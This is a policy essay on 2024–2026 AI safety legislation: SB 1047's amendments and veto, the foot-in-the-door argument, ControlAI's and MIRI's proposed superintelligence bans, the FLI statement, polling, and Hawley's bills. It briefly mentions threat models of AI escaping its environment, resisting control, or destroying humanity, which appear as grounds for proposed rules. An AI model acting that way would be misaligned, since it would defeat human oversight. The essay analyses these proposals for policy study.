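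Chilson was right that people worried about AI catastrophe had access to a lot of money, but little of it went to lobbying for laws. A former employee of the group later roughly estimated that direct advocacy received $20 million a year out of $800 million for AI safety as a whole.

In 2024 several donors wrote the group six-figure checks after a half-hour video call. In 2025 its funding fell by more than half, and Longview Philanthropy, the Long-Term Future Fund and MIRI were among those that declined to help. Chilson used the group's bill to show how far the movement would go and MIRI as an example of where its thinking leads, but MIRI was unwilling to fund the group.

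The funders' refusal does not show that they opposed licensing, however, because the reported reasons concern the organization or the value of lobbying, not the bill. Green-Lowe said the funders gave him no specific criticism of the group's work. Some preferred other projects, some had lost faith in politics, and some had heard from third parties that the group was a poor investment. In a later comment, Green-Lowe blamed funders for giving too much weight to the loss of interest by "Thomas", presumably the former director Thomas Larsen. The former employee thought the group had made mistakes, such as hiring too quickly and failing to agree on a direction, but also that funders held advocacy to too high a standard.

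The group stopped most of its work and laid off most of its staff in June 2025, little more than a month after the RAIA became public. According to the Center for AI Policy's *Donate* page, a small reserve remained for confidential reviews of federal bills and for a volunteer network, and a restart would cost about $150,000 a month for at least six months, or $900,000. The former employee knew of no other advocacy group still developing a complete legislative framework on that scale.

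## California's SB 1047 and the foot-in-the-door argument

The RAAIA had no sponsor in Congress, so legislators in 2024 fought instead over a milder AI safety bill in California. State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced SB 1047 on February 7, two months before the Center for AI Policy announced its RAAIA draft. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund had the most influence on the bill's regulations, according to Eric He's *As Congress stalls on AI regulation, sweeping California proposal would set benchmark* (2024). Another advocacy group, Economic Security California, worked mainly on a separate part of the bill to create a public computing cluster for researchers and startups.

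### The bill in early 2024

SB 1047 at first covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP and any others that performed about as well.

A developer had two legal ways to begin a training run. It could determine that the model would not have a "hazardous capability", such as making it much easier to kill large numbers of people with a biological weapon or to do $500 million of damage through cyberattacks. The developer had to be able to reasonably exclude that possibility, with a margin for safety, but didn't have to be certain. Otherwise, it could train the model if it took precautions, including protection against theft, a written safety plan and the ability to shut the model down. It could not begin training if an unreasonable risk of catastrophe remained.

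The March 20 version of the bill required a developer that declared its model safe to certify this under penalty of perjury, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee (2024). Perjury in California carries up to four years in prison, but prosecutors must prove that the person knowingly lied. The bill also protected a developer that made a good-faith error if it reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until it complied.

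A new state office, the Frontier Model Division, would have reviewed the certificates, written safety guidance, accredited outside auditors and advised the attorney general on possible violations. The committee's list of the Division's duties did not include approving or refusing training runs, but developers that took the precautionary route would have had to implement its guidance.

SB 1047 would have required developers and companies that operate large computing clusters to be able to shut models down, but no official could have ordered a shutdown alone. The attorney general would have had to ask a court, which could have ordered a model shut down or deleted only in response to harm or an imminent threat to public safety. The RAAIA, by contrast, would have let an administrator or the president halt the whole industry.

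### What Wiener changed, and who asked

The state Senate passed the bill 32 to 1 on May 21. Over the summer, amendments in the Assembly placed the Division under a new Board of Frontier Models and removed the exemption for models that developers had certified as safe.

On July 23, Anthropic (2024) wrote that it would support the bill only if legislators made a long list of changes. The company thought the state should require developers to publish a safety plan but shouldn't dictate what was in it. Under its proposal, a developer would share liability for a catastrophe if its poor plan had contributed to it. Anthropic argued that nobody yet knew the best safety practices well enough to write them into law. Its own plan was less than a year old, and the company had found many ambiguities in it when first applying it to a product.

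Wiener announced his amendments on August 15. Calvin listed them for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*.

| Provision | After August 15 | What Anthropic had requested |
|---|---|---|
| Certification under penalty of perjury | Replaced by a statement of compliance, with no new criminal liability | Remove it |
| Frontier Model Division | Abolished; its main duties go to the existing Government Operations Agency, which the Board oversees | Abolish it |
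| Civil penalties before any harm | Only for an imminent risk or threat to public safety | Narrow them sharply |
| Court-ordered shutdown or deletion | No longer named in the bill | Replace deletion with secure storage of a few copies |
| Uniform public prices for models and computing | Removed | Remove them |
| Developers' ability to shut down their models | Kept | No request to remove it |
| Cloud companies' duties to identify customers and be able to shut models down | Kept | Remove them |

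The amendments followed Anthropic's letter closely, and Wiener said they took the company's concerns into account, according to Los Angeles Times' *This controversial California AI bill was amended to quell Silicon Valley fears* (2024). KQED's *California's Most Contested AI Bill Is Up for a Vote* reported that Wiener also said he had made the changes largely to improve the bill's chances with lawmakers and Governor Newsom while the state faced a huge budget deficit. One of the changes, dropping a proposed new agency, would save the state money.

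In a second letter, on August 21, Anthropic (2024) described the amended bill as halfway between the original bill and the one it had wanted. It thought the benefits now "likely outweigh" the costs but wasn't certain. One remaining worry was that the attorney general could seek a court order against a developer before any harm had occurred.

Many opponents did not change their position after the bill was amended. Eight California members of Congress had urged a veto on the day of the amendments. Four days later, the House Science Committee Democrats (2024) acknowledged the improvements but said the bill still had substantial problems. Russell Wald of Stanford's institute for human-centered AI thought the changes were more about "optics than substance".

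California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), the text that went to Newsom, covered a new model only if its training took more than 10²⁶ FLOP and cost more than $100 million. At the price and chip speed from the earlier examples, $2 an hour and 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, the two tests nearly coincide:

10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ × 3,600) ≈ 69 million hours, or about $139 million

If the price of chip time halved, the same run would cost about $69 million and the bill would no longer cover it. The Government Operations Agency would have had to update the compute threshold every year from 2027, but it could not have lowered the dollar threshold, which would only have risen with inflation. The RAAIA had no comparable protection for smaller developers.

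A violation that caused harm or an imminent threat carried a civil penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the training computation, or up to 30 percent for later violations. The developer in the example could owe about $14 million for a first violation and $42 million for a later one. The bill also prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. The developer would judge that risk itself and would not need a permit, but the attorney general could challenge its judgment in court.

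The Assembly passed this version 48 to 16 on August 28, and the Senate agreed 30 to 9 the next day, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory.

### How opponents linked it to harsher proposals

Neil Chilson's article in Reason, written before the August amendments, discussed SB 1047 directly after the RAAIA. He thought SB 1047 could have "a similarly authoritarian effect" despite its milder language. He called the language "deceptively milder" and said this was partly why the bill had passed the state Senate.

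To support his claim that SB 1047 only looked mild, Chilson wrote that its Frontier Model Division could impose custom conditions on a research proposal or "block it entirely". The RAAIA would have given its agency those powers, but the Senate committee didn't list them among the Division's duties. Anthropic didn't mention them either in its July letter, which asked for the Division to be abolished. Chilson also wrote that developers would have to prove their product could never cause critical damage, although the bill's standard was reasonableness. He objected to that word too, because it appeared more than 30 times and he expected the Division to decide what it meant.

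Chilson had a better argument about discretion. Anthropic, which wanted some regulation, also warned that the Division would have "very wide latitude" and that its political agenda might harm startups and independent developers. A regulator can put a lot of pressure on companies without issuing permits, particularly if the state can sue them before anything has gone wrong. Wiener's amendments reduced this danger about a month after Chilson's article.

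Brian Chau, who had attacked the 2023 paper on licensing, campaigned against the bill as executive director of Alliance for the Future. His Reason article, *California Lawmakers Face Backlash Over Doomsday-Driven AI Bill*, linked SB 1047 to harsher measures through their funding. He wrote that billionaires such as Sam Bankman-Fried and Dustin Moskovitz had backed the AI safety movement, which had pushed to pause AI research. The article didn't mention the RAAIA or any other draft. After the veto, a bulletin from Alliance for the Future again described the bill's co-sponsor by its links to effective altruist donors.

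In *The Endgame of California's Anti-AI Bill*, a post in his newsletter From the New World, Chau wrote that the August amendments had improved the bill, most notably on criminal liability. He also wrote that the bill would previously have led to "arresting researchers for publishing open source models", but the perjury clause was about false certificates. He claimed that Wiener had merely renamed the Frontier Model Division as the Board of Frontier Models, but the Board already existed, and Wiener had expanded it from five members to nine. Chau was right that much of the Division's work would continue. The Government Operations Agency would take over its guidance and could also write binding rules for auditors, which the Division could not.

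The opposition was much larger than Chau's group. The startup incubator Y Combinator and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz each organized a letter that more than a hundred startups signed. The AI researcher Fei-Fei Li feared the bill would harm open-source and academic work. Andrew Ng, another AI researcher, thought legislators should regulate applications of AI rather than the technology itself. Someone could hold either view without believing that SB 1047 would lead to anything worse.

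### The argument in steps

The foot-in-the-door argument is a kind of slippery-slope argument. A later post by the law professor Eugene Volokh, The Volokh Conspiracy's *Same-Sex Marriage and Slippery Slopes*, gives its general form: a law that is harmless or even moderately good should still fail if it makes a much worse one more likely. Applied to AI, it has four premises:

1. A modest law, such as one requiring safety plans, would do little harm and might do some good.
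2. A drastic law, with permits, emergency shutdowns and prison terms, would be very harmful.
3. Passing the modest law would make the drastic one more likely than it would otherwise be.
4. The added risk of the drastic law outweighs the good the modest one would do.

The conclusion is that legislators should reject the modest law. The last two premises amount to a comparison:

(chance of the drastic law if the modest one passes − chance if it fails) × harm of the drastic law > benefit of the modest law

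Suppose the modest law is worth $1 billion to the public and the drastic one would cost $50 billion. The argument succeeds if passing the modest law raises the chance of the drastic one by more than two percentage points. For someone who thinks permits would ruin the industry, even a very small increase is enough. Concessions often fail to satisfy opponents because making a bill milder doesn't necessarily make the next bill less likely.

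Chilson and Chau didn't quite make the foot-in-the-door argument, because both thought SB 1047 was terrible in itself. In *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (2003), Volokh pointed out that people who dislike both a modest law and the stricter one that might follow often use slippery-slope arguments to persuade listeners who like the modest one.

A model bill like the RAAIA mainly supports the second premise, by showing in detail what a drastic law might contain, but it also gives some support to the third. Volokh thought a further push was more likely when a movement's leaders had already said they wanted the broader law. He defended what he called the ad hominem heuristic, a presumption against modest proposals from groups that also want radical ones. Busy voters can't study every bill, so judging a bill partly by its supporters may be rational. But a strong case for the bill can overcome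 the presumption, and Volokh admitted that the heuristic makes political debate nastier and can defeat useful laws. The presumption is also weaker when different people wrote the two texts, as with SB 1047 and the RAAIA.

### Three ways one law can lead to another

Volokh's main contribution was to ask how the slide from a safety plan to a permit would happen. He argued that legislators might see the difference clearly and still choose to move from one to the other.

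A first law can lower the cost of a later one by funding things that both need. Volokh imagines a vote on street cameras. Twenty percent of voters want no cameras, 20 percent want cameras with tapes that the police soon erase, and 60 percent want face recognition and permanent archives. Three in ten people in each of the last two groups think any cameras would cost too much. If the city proposes the full system immediately, it gets 60 × 0.7 = 42 percent and fails. Basic cameras get (20 + 60) × 0.7 = 56 percent and pass. Once the cameras are up, the objection about cost disappears, and 60 percent vote to add face recognition, even though nobody has changed their mind about privacy.

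This mechanism fits an AI agency well. A permit system needs experienced staff, a list of large developers and a way to find out who is training what. SB 1047 would have provided part of this by requiring cloud companies to keep records on customers who bought enough computation to train a covered model. It would also have required developers and cloud companies to build shutdown mechanisms that a later emergency law could use. Jason Green-Lowe of the Center for AI Policy made much the same argument for his own 2025 draft, which he thought would help the government prepare for a halt. Dropping the proposed Frontier Model Division from the bill reduced the risk but didn't remove it.

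A compute threshold is even easier to reuse. Once a law defines which models it covers and companies already calculate their training compute, legislators can add a permit requirement in a sentence or lower the threshold. The $100 million floor in SB 1047 would have stopped the agency from covering small developers, but a later legislature could have repealed it.

**Changed attitudes.** People who know little about a subject may take the existence of a law as evidence that it is needed. Volokh cites a survey in which support for racial preferences in federal contracting rose from 43 to 57 percent when people heard that Congress had enacted them. He expected this effect to be strongest on complicated subjects where few voters have firm opinions, and AI was such a subject in 2024. A law about models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP might convince people that such models are dangerous, even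 though no model seemed to have used that much compute when Wiener introduced the bill. The effect should be weaker when the public sees a law as a favor to special interests, so Chau's attacks on billionaire donors could have made this kind of slide less likely even if the bill had passed.

Passing one bill can build political momentum for the next. Legislators don't know how powerful a movement is, so they judge it partly by whether it wins. If SB 1047 had become law over the objections of Meta, Andreessen Horowitz and former House Speaker Nancy Pelosi, AI safety groups would have looked much stronger in the next fight. But winning can make supporters complacent. Donations to American anti-alcohol groups fell sharply after Prohibition began, and their opponents soon outspent them. Volokh suggested that a compromise in which each side gains something would give neither side momentum.

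### Two past disputes

Gun owners have long warned that registration leads to confiscation. They can cite Pete Shields, founder of the group that became Handgun Control, Inc., who in 1976 described a plan to make nearly all private possession of handguns illegal, with registration as one step. Volokh notes that confiscation of some guns followed registration in England, New York City and Australia. He thought registration lists probably made confiscation easier and therefore more likely, but he couldn't be sure.

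In two of these cases, public horror at a mass shooting probably mattered more than the registers. Britain banned most handguns after a gunman killed 16 children and their teacher in Dunblane in 1996, and Australia banned many rifles after a gunman killed 35 people at Port Arthur the same year. Registration also doesn't always lead to confiscation. Americans have had to register machine guns with the federal government since 1934, and when Congress banned new ones for civilians in 1986, it let owners keep those already registered.

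Supporters of abortion rights used the same form of argument against small restrictions, including bans on the procedure that opponents call partial-birth abortion. Congress banned that procedure in 2003, and the Supreme Court upheld the ban in 2007. In 2022 the Court overruled *Roe v. Wade*, and more than a dozen states then banned almost all abortions. Those who had warned that small restrictions would lead to larger ones were right about their opponents' goal.

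Their argument was weaker if they thought the small laws would be the main cause. The Court overruled *Roe* after President Trump appointed three new justices, and it might well have done so even if Congress had never passed the 2003 ban. Gradual restrictions did contribute something, because the 2022 case was about Mississippi's ban on most abortions after 15 weeks of pregnancy. Without a law of that kind, the justices would have had to wait for another case.

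Both disputes support taking a movement's stated goals seriously, but neither shows that the modest law caused the drastic one. Volokh avoided detailed case studies because nobody can observe what would have happened without the first law. The gun cases suggest that a disaster would do more than a small state office to create demand for a drastic AI law. The office would mainly affect how easily the government could act on that demand.

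The two histories also bear on one of Volokh's proposed remedies. He argued that people can accept a small restriction more comfortably if a constitutional right blocks the large one. Gun owners gained such protection in 2008, when the Supreme Court's *Heller* decision recognized an individual right to own guns. But Volokh observed in *Slippery Slope June* that the vote was 5 to 4 and a later Court might overrule the decision. Abortion rights supporters lost their protection that way. If courts decided that publishing model weights is protected speech, AI developers would have less reason to fear a modest law, but only while that decision stood.

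### When blocking a modest law backfires

The third premise can also be false in a way that favors the modest law. Volokh acknowledged in his footnotes that defeating a small measure sometimes makes the large one more likely, because voters who want action become angry at the people who blocked it. The difference between the two chances in the comparison above would then be negative, and someone who feared permits would have a reason to vote for safety plans.

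The legal scholar Peter Salib (2025) made a related case in *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand Is Worth Many*, addressing people who worry about AI disasters but keep finding fault with actual bills. He argued that if laws like SB 1047 fail, the likely result is a worse law or none. He is skeptical of AI regulation in general and thinks the average AI bill is horrible, so he expected whatever came next to be worse than a bill that let companies choose their own precautions.

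This reply is most convincing if a disaster happens. Legislators who already have a moderate law can amend it, while those who have none may adopt whatever complete bill is available, and the Center for AI Policy wanted to have one ready. But a disaster under a moderate law might also convince people that moderation had failed. Salib gave reasons for his view but did not test it. He also saw little appetite among legislators for draconian rules. If he was right, there was little pressure for a drastic law, so the foot-in-the-door argument and the reply to it both matter less. SB 1047 can't settle the question because it never took effect, though the state laws that followed it provide some evidence.

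### The veto

Newsom didn't use the foot-in-the-door argument in his message vetoing the bill on September 29, 2024. The message contains no suggestion that SB 1047 would lead to permits or a ban, and no mention of the RAAIA, effective altruism or anyone's donors (Newsom, 2024).

Newsom's main objection was that the bill regulated models by their size and cost. He thought this could give the public "a false sense of security" because it left out smaller, specialized models. He also complained that the bill ignored whether a system was used in high-risk settings or handled sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large model. He wanted rules that could keep up with the technology and were based on evidence about what AI systems could do.

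Parts of Newsom's veto message point toward more regulation and would not have reassured someone who feared a gradual slide toward strict control. A law that covered dangerous small models would affect many more developers than SB 1047 would have. Newsom also agreed with Wiener that the state couldn't wait for a catastrophe, called for safety protocols and "severe consequences for bad actors", and said that California might have to act alone if Congress did nothing.

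The most important opponents of SB 1047 publicly objected mostly to the bill itself. Members of Congress criticized its basic design, and Pelosi called it "well-intentioned but ill informed". Newsom similarly described it as well-intentioned but badly aimed. His veto message may leave out some of his reasons, though. He had heard from Pelosi, other members of Congress and much of the technology industry, and some of them may have made the foot-in-the-door argument to him privately.

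## Proposals to prohibit superintelligence and who supported them, 2024 to 2025

In October 2024, within weeks of Newsom's veto, the British campaign group ControlAI published *A Narrow Path*, which proposed a worldwide ban on building superintelligence for at least 20 years. The plan went well beyond licensing under the RAAIA, which would give a company a permit if its precautions were good enough. ControlAI believed no company's precautions could be good enough, because nobody yet knew how to control an AI much more capable than people.

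*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) already contained draft text for a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development. Over the next year, similar proposals became much more detailed, and the idea of a ban gained supporters far outside the AI safety movement.

### ControlAI's plan

The plan has three phases. Countries would first pass laws and create institutions to stop anyone from developing AI that people can't control. They would then build an international system strong enough to survive rivalry between governments. Scientists would work toward very powerful AI under human control only after that system was in place.

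ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, a brief for governments, describes a national regulator with similar aims. A developer would need a license to train a model using more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Cloud companies and data centers would need one if their machines could perform more than 10¹⁷ operations per second, and would have to identify their customers. A third license would cover applications built on a licensed model, which the regulator would grant automatically if the application didn't make the model significantly more capable.

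The limit for data centers is low. The H100, an AI chip made by Nvidia, performs about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, so about a hundred of them would require a license:

10¹⁷ ÷ (9.9 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 101 chips

Even at full speed, those chips would need 10⁸ seconds, or more than three years, to reach 10²⁵ FLOP. The rule would therefore cover many data centers that couldn't realistically train a licensed model on their own. That makes sense if the worry is that a developer might split one training run across several sites.

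On top of the licenses, the regulator would enforce four prohibitions, which would apply to models of any size:

- AI that surpasses human intelligence in general tasks
- AI without a safety case, meaning a robust argument that it won't use its dangerous abilities
- AI that can escape the environment it runs in, or that has access to outside systems the regulator considers unsafe
- AI that improves or develops other AI

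A company that broke one of these rules could lose its licenses and its AI systems, and the regulator could pursue criminal charges against it. The brief doesn't specify prison terms. A safety board could also order the shutdown of models or applications.

The fourth prohibition drew the most objections, even from sympathetic readers. One thought it would be either too unpopular to enact or too weak to be useful. ControlAI replied that it had limited the rule to "found systems", which are produced by mathematical optimization rather than written by a programmer, and that this covered only a very small subset of AI activities. Another reader pointed out that the definition seemed to include nearly every useful AI system, including ChatGPT. That reader was right about the definition, since developers train all such models by optimization. The rule would still have allowed ordinary uses of ChatGPT,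 but a company that used a chatbot to help write the code for its next model might have broken it.

### The book and MIRI's draft agreement

In September 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, and Nate Soares, its president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone on Earth, and they call for a worldwide halt. Governments would gather the computing power that could train or run more capable AI in places where several countries could monitor it. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that no one be allowed more than about eight of the best AI chips of 2024 without monitoring. They would also outlaw publishing research on more powerful and efficient AI techniques. If a country built a rogue data center and ignored every warning, they say, other countries should be ready to destroy it. The book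 is for a general audience and doesn't propose specific criminal sentences for individuals.

Its website went further toward a legal text. If Anyone Builds It's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* would forbid every party to develop superintelligence, or seek to, "by any means". In November, MIRI's technical governance team published a full draft with almost the same opening article (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*). The United States and China would lead a coalition of countries that limited training as follows:

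| Training computation | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors at the site must approve the run in writing, and it may use only techniques on an approved list |
| More than 10²⁴ FLOP | Forbidden |
| More than 10²³ FLOP of further training on an existing model | Forbidden |

MIRI's ban would start at the same threshold as the RAAIA's lightest duties. It would prohibit training the 70-billion-parameter model from the earlier examples. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 existing models exceeded the threshold. People could keep using those models, and an international technical body could allow training runs above the threshold for purposes such as self-driving cars and medicine.

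Anyone with more than 16 H100s or their equivalent (about $500,000 worth in 2025) would have to keep them in a declared facility that inspectors could visit. With 16 chips, a developer could reach 10²² FLOP in about a week but would need two years to reach 10²⁴.

Scher and colleagues would also ban research that made general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train, including teaching and publishing it. They call research bans "normally a bad idea", but their limits would soon fail without one. They cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls to a third every year. Since 3⁴ is 81 and 3⁵ is 243, it falls a hundredfold in a little over four years:

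10²⁴ FLOP ÷ 100 = 10²² FLOP

By then, someone with 16 chips could do in a week, without being monitored, what the agreement was written to forbid. The government would have to either lower the limits until they covered home computers or stop the research.

Each country would set its own penalties for forbidden research. The draft requires only that the penalties be proportionate and strong enough to deter people. A commentary adds that they "may need to be severe" and cites the prison terms for leaking nuclear secrets. A footnote suggests that governments consider treating the deliberate pursuit of superintelligence as a crime against humanity. Inspectors could interview researchers and track where they worked, and whistleblowers could get asylum.

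The coalition would start with sanctions and visa bans against a country that broke the rules. As a last resort, any member could sabotage, seize or bomb the equipment, even in countries that had never signed. The attacker would have to explain publicly what it was targeting and when it would stop, and it couldn't use the attack to take territory. The proposal thus set out a procedure for the kind of attack Yudkowsky had described in 2023, when he said governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data center by airstrike. His critics often cite that remark, as Techdirt did.

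MIRI's draft was much more drastic than the RAAIA, the Center for AI Policy bill that Chilson had used in 2024 to suggest how far people like MIRI would go. By the end of 2025 MIRI had published its own text, so opponents no longer had to infer its aims from another group's bill. The text gave MIRI's reasons and admitted that the agreement would mean lost benefits, the end of America's lead in AI, and some risk of authoritarian abuse. Scher and colleagues also admitted that the political will for such an agreement did not exist. They described a gradual version that would begin with transparency and confidence-building and end with the full ban. Opponents of modest laws could cite this as clear evidence that some advocates see such laws as first steps.

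But MIRI was an outlier among safety groups. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, MIRI offered funders "moral clarity", while most people in AI safety were uncertain and confused. Even people who wanted a ban disagreed about where to set the limit. In his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*, Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, proposed limiting training runs to 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousand times MIRI's limit. Under his plan, the American government would first ask companies to stop larger runs, then introduce oversight and licensing.

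### The October 2025 statement

The Future of Life Institute got much wider support by leaving out almost all of these details. Its *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025), released on October 22, called for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" that would last until scientists broadly agreed that it could be built safely and kept under control, and until the public strongly supported building it.

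The statement called for a ban that could be lifted only with both scientific agreement and public consent. It didn't specify who would judge whether scientists agreed, or whether the public's consent had to come from one country or from all of them. It had no compute limit, penalty or enforcement agency. An accompanying note said that AI tools might bring great health and prosperity, and distinguished them from superintelligence, which would significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks.

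The first signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists who developed modern AI, and five Nobel laureates. Signatories on the right included Steve Bannon, President Trump's former chief strategist, and the broadcaster Glenn Beck. President Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, former Irish president Mary Robinson and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak also signed, according to Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*. Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) led with the Duke and Duchess of Sussex. The Future of Life Institute counted more than 15,000 signatures on the first day, and the total later passed 50,000, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65*.

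Dastin (2025), writing for Reuters, took Bannon's support as a sign of growing unease about AI on the populist right, while people with ties to Silicon Valley held influential posts in the Trump administration. Dean Ball, who helped write that administration's AI Action Plan, had told 80,000 Hours a month earlier that people who fear AI catastrophe are "more at home on the political right" than on the left. He thought many progressive critics of AI disliked technology companies too much to believe they were about to build anything so important.

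This coalition made it harder to describe a ban as the project of a few effective altruists and their donors, but it is much weaker evidence of support for any particular law. Scher and colleagues presented their agreement as an illustration of how the statement's prohibition could work in practice, but nobody who signed the statement in October had endorsed inspectors in data centers or a limit of 16 chips. Bannon and Rice might well have rejected the agreement because it gave China a seat on its governing council.

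### What the polls asked

The institute released a poll with the statement. In a national survey of 2,000 American adults, 64 percent thought superhuman AI shouldn't be developed until it was proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. Only 5 percent supported what the institute called the status quo of fast, unregulated development.

The survey's wording matters far more than its random error, which for a simple random sample of 2,000 people is usually within about two percentage points. "Until it is proven safe and controllable" gives respondents a reason to say yes, since hardly anyone wants to defend building something unsafe, and "unregulated" makes the opposite answer sound reckless. The 64 percent also combines supporters of two very different policies, with some wanting proof first and others wanting a permanent ban.

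In January 2025, YouGov polled 2,344 British adults about AI laws on behalf of ControlAI, and TIME reported the results. 87 percent supported a law requiring developers to prove their systems safe before release, but only 60 percent supported a law against developing "smarter-than-human" AI. More than a quarter of the sample apparently wanted safety checks without wanting a ban. The phrase "smarter than human" is loose, and respondents might have pictured a film robot, a better chatbot or a machine that wins at chess.

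Neither headline question mentioned the drawbacks of a ban or how governments would enforce it. Support might fall if the question mentioned foreign inspectors or the loss of new medical tools, and rise if it mentioned the scientists who expect a catastrophe. The polls are decent evidence that the public was wary of superintelligence in 2025, but they can't show that voters wanted MIRI's agreement, or even that they had thought about the subject before being polled.

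### Hawley's two bills

Lawmakers, as well as advocacy groups, wrote severe AI bills. On January 29, 2025, Senator Josh Hawley introduced the *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025*, days after a cheap and capable model from the Chinese company DeepSeek had sent American technology stocks plunging. The bill would ban imports of AI technology from China and exports of it to China. It would also stop American companies from doing AI research in China or with Chinese companies, and from investing in Chinese AI, according to his office's *Hawley Introduces Legislation to Decouple American AI Development from Communist China*.

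DigiAlps' *20 years in jail or $1 million fine* reported that violations of the trade ban could bring up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine. These are also the maximum criminal penalties under existing export-control law. The maximum sentence in Hawley's bill was in the same range as the RAAIA's felony sentences, although a judge could impose much less. His bill arguably applied to more ordinary conduct. If downloading a Chinese model counts as importing it, a student with a laptop could commit the offense, whereas the RAAIA's felonies mainly threatened people who ran or financed large training projects.

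Hawley introduced his second bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025), with Richard Blumenthal on September 29. It would create a testing program in the Department of Energy for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers would have to take part and hand over their code, training data and model weights on request. Nobody could release a covered model, including an open-source one, without complying. Violators would be fined at least $1 million a day, with no maximum, but the bill has no prison terms.

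The senators' bill makes a model's release depend on the developer taking part and supplying information, but it doesn't set safety criteria that the model must meet. A developer that cooperated fully could apparently release a model that had done badly on every test. Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) overstated the bill when it reported that developers couldn't release a model until it met safety criteria.

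In this respect the bill was milder than the licensing framework the same two senators had announced in 2023. It also limited officials in ways the RAAIA hadn't. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it, and a new definition of the covered models would need an act of Congress. But the department would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight within 360 days, with recommendations on licensing. The department would also develop options for preventing or managing superintelligence, "including potential nationalization". Nationalization would go further than the RAAIA, which would have let the government seize equipment in an emergency.

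Hawley's bills drew milder criticism than the RAAIA, which had been attacked as extreme. Gupta and Reddie (2025), in *The Hawley Act Threatens AI Innovation*, criticized the China bill as bad policy, calling it "sweeping" and saying it would damage American technical dominance. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* also called the testing bill "sweeping". The criticism closest to the 2024 attacks came from an industrial security blog, Chemical Facility Security News, whose *Review* (2025) called the testing program a "de facto regulatory scheme" that was certain to turn into active regulation.

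That is the foot-in-the-door argument, and it fits this bill better than it fitted SB 1047. This bill itself orders officials to draft the next step, so nobody has to guess at a movement's intentions. However, the blog's prediction was about the bill, not a network of people behind it.

A few reactions can't prove a double standard. The testing bill got a milder reception partly because it was milder. The China bill is a better comparison because its prison terms were as frightening as most of the RAAIA's, but Hawley had advantages over the Center for AI Policy. He was an elected senator with a public record, so nobody could present his bill as the leaked thoughts of an obscure group. He also justified it by competition with China rather than by human extinction. Long prison sentences are familiar in American law for trading with a rival country but not for training software.

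### What opponents of a ban argued

In *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, his review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book for Reason, Chilson (2026) wrote that they supported an extraordinary claim with a chain of thought experiments instead of extraordinary evidence. In 2024 he had mostly argued about what a bill would let officials do. Now he disputed whether the danger existed at all, and if it doesn't, the details of the treaty hardly matter. Some reviewers who knew the AI safety debate well were also unconvinced. In *More Was Possible*, Collier found the book less coherent than Yudkowsky and Soares's earlier work and thought they hadn't fully explained its premises. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, treated the central issues as still open.

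The book's weaknesses don't show that the risk is zero. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10 percent chance of extinction would justify a halt. To rebut this, a critic has to show that the chance is far smaller or that the halt wouldn't reduce it.

Ball objected that the October statement was too vague to turn into policy. He publicly debated the issue with Max Tegmark, a physicist and president of the Future of Life Institute (Shapira, in *Max Tegmark vs Dean Ball*). Ball supported some regulation, having drafted a transparency statute himself, and he took the possibility of superintelligence seriously. He has since become head of strategic futures at OpenAI, and a senior Trump administration official has attacked his views on regulation, according to Axios' *Top Pentagon official blasts OpenAI's Dean Ball* (2026).

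The definitions in circulation in 2025 support his complaint:

| Text | What counts as superintelligence |
|---|---|
| October statement | AI that significantly outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks |
| ControlAI's brief | AI that surpasses human intelligence in general tasks |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | AI that works autonomously for long periods, matches or exceeds people in most fields, and might change itself in ways that escape human control |
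| MIRI's agreement | AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity |

An AI that only matched people in most fields might meet the senators' definition but would fall well short of the statement's. MIRI's definition is useless as a test, because nobody can safely check whether a system meets it. Scher and colleagues therefore presume that anyone who breaks the training limits is trying to build superintelligence. Officials can then enforce the ban by counting operations, but it also forbids a great many harmless models. With the science of 2025, it was very hard to write a ban that was both precise and limited to dangerous systems. That problem was still unsolved in 2026, when the Sanders-Casar bill brought a criminal ban to Congress.

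Supporters could answer that waiting for a precise definition is dangerous. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on MIRI's proposal, compares AI development to driving toward a cliff in fog, where not knowing the location of the edge is a reason to brake early. The analogy works only for people who already believe that AI development is heading toward disaster.

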